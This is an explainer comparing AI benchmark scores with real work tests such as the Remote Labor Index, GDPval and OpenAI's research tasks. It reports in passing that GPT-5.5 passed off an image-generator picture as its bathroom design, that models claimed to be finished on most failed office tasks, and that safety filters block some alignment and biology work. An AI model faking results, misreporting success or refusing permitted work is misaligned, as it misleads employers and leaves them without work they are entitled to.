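The distances are harder to interpret. A jump from 21% to 41% doesn't make Fable 5.2 twice as capable, and the five-point gap doesn't make it only 3% more capable. On an S-shaped curve like the ones behind the index, these results imply a slope of about 0.2, close to the steeper of the two that Epoch AI uses as examples. On that curve, five extra points would have quite different effects depending on where a model started:

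| Projects completed before | After five more index points |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 6% |
| 21% | 41% |
| 90% | 96% |

As with the five-digit sums, a small improvement on each part can have a large effect when one bad part makes the whole fail. If a project has ten parts, a model that gets each part right 86% of the time completes 22% of projects, while one that gets each right 92% of the time completes 43%. Udari Sehwag, who helped create the Remote Labor Index, makes a similar diagnosis in HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, saying that agents have to understand the brief, complete every part and fit the parts together.

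A five-point lead on a benchmark may make no visible difference on easy work. If two models can both write a good email, an employer gains nothing by using the higher-scoring one to write it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable for tasks that are difficult, complex or long.

The effect also depends on the kind of work. Kan and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 scored 12% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% on GDPx, the test of 206 professional tasks on which GPT-6.2 Astra did badly at software engineering. Fable 5.2's score is about a third higher, though with so few tasks the true figure could be anything from no increase to a doubling. GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the index, scored 19.3%.

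Some of these scores also reflect what a model is allowed to do. Both leading models have safety filters that sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Kan and colleagues published a second ranking without those fields, and think either version is defensible. The first ranking, which counts refusals as failures, is more useful to an employer who needs biology work done, but someone comparing the models' abilities has good reason to use the second.

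### Jagged ability

Success rates can differ as much between tasks in one job as between two models. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how much coding agents were speeding up the company's own research and where they remained uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

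An average of these two rates would describe few real jobs. A researcher whose tasks are 80% monitoring and 20% serving code could expect an agent to complete 68% of them. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 36%, even though the model and its index score are the same.

Researchers call this unevenness jagged, especially when it doesn't match what people find easy or hard. The Center for AI Safety gives examples from freelance work. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

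In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick argues that the gaps in the newest models' abilities, which used to be mainly simple errors and invented facts, are now in taste and judgement, and so are harder to describe. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", defining AGI for this purpose as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer.

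In one test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. The model researched the course, wrote a piece on each of its 35 major works and built a website. Mollick found no major errors, and thought the result would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but found none of them on its own.

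Mollick also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year while taking twenty minutes of his time a month. The model compared 22 ideas and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about parks and water projects before the projects went out to bid. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had written it. He stopped before the model could run the business, so the test gives little evidence of how it would have handled the months of sales and customer service afterward.

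These are one expert's impressions of a few tasks he chose himself, so they can't provide a success rate. They help explain how a model can impress an expert and still fail Epoch AI's standard. Mollick could point out what was wrong, whereas Epoch AI's models had one attempt and no feedback.

### Why high scores don't guarantee usable work

Missing context is a common explanation for these failures. An employee knows what a manager likes, what the company tried last year and whom to ask. Ho thought Claude's article suffered partly because Claude had too little information about his preferences as a writer. But models still fell short when Epoch AI gave them about as much context as a new employee would have, and the projects in the Remote Labor Index come with all the information needed to complete them. Missing context therefore can't explain most of the failures in these tests, though it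 may explain many in ordinary offices.

A more convincing explanation is that much of this work is hard to grade, so developers can't automatically reward a clear chart the way they can a correct proof. As this explanation would predict, Hong and colleagues found better results on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

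AI judges don't yet solve this problem. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its average matched human judgements of four older models. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. Its three-dimensional model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, an AI judge has to open the design file in the right program and inspect the geometry, which current models do poorly. Training a model on the judge's decisions could therefore reward fakes. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking progress.

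Long work also gives a model more chances to go wrong, particularly if it doesn't check itself. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus had announced it was finished in 72% of its failed office tasks, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. An employer can plan around a model that reports when it is stuck, but has to check everything from one that reports success whether or not it has succeeded.

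However, the time a person needs is a poor guide to where models fail. In October, success on OpenAI's research tasks was 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours and still 35% for those that would take four to eight. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. This limits one of the best results for the combined score behind the index, which predicted how long a software task models could complete. Length is a good measure of difficulty in software, but the Center for AI Safety found it a poor one for freelance work.

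The remaining explanation is that models are trained for the tests, the problem that Goodhart's law describes. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching to the SAT, an American college entrance exam. None of the tests of real work can show how much of the gap comes from such training, because a model with weak judgement would fail in the same ways without it.

### Real-work tests are benchmarks too

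Tests built from real jobs, like other benchmarks, have a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, though critics of benchmarks often treat them as real work. Their results also differ. Brand and Burnham compared three such tests in February 2026, including GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score |
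|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, written by experts | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480, written by experts | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240, from past projects | 29 hours | 4% |

Someone looking for a measure of how well AI can do professional work could have chosen a score of 4% or 74%, depending on the benchmark. The percentages measure slightly different things. APEX-Agents uses an AI to check answers against a rubric, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare them with a person's work. The tasks also differ, since GDPval asks mostly for research and writing, and the Remote Labor Index asks mostly for pictures, video and other media, which are harder for models.

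The selection of tasks leaves out much of what makes jobs difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Their final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. All three tests give the model one set of instructions and no chance to ask what the client meant. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models with high scores to be useful in practice, but they don't expect the scores to show that AI can replace whole jobs. GDPval supports their caution, because models matched its human experts within months while the economic effects of AI remained modest.

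Epoch AI's test is closer to a real job but much smaller. A model that fails all 11 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 24% on similar tasks. Epoch AI also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test hard, but the score then understates how much of the work they can do.

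A work test can also stop being an independent check on benchmark scores. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the Remote Labor Index's projects private, but a developer could pay freelancers for thousands of similar projects to train on. Epoch AI's four-axis index already includes the Remote Labor Index among its benchmarks, so agreement between the two would no longer be outside evidence for the four-axis index.

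### How quickly the gap has narrowed

The low scores have since risen. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Between March and October 2026, the success rate on OpenAI's research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

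A model can be worth using even if it often fails. Suppose a project takes a person 29 hours, checking an AI's version takes two, and a failed version is useless. If the model succeeds 41% of the time, trying it first saves about 10 hours per project on average. With a 2.5% success rate, trying it first would waste more than an hour. The break-even point is about 7%, which the best models passed between February and July 2026.

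OpenAI's researchers seem to have made a similar calculation. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some of them use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, even though the agents fail at more than half of the multi-hour tasks. Brand and Burnham expect other professions to change as programming has, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking.
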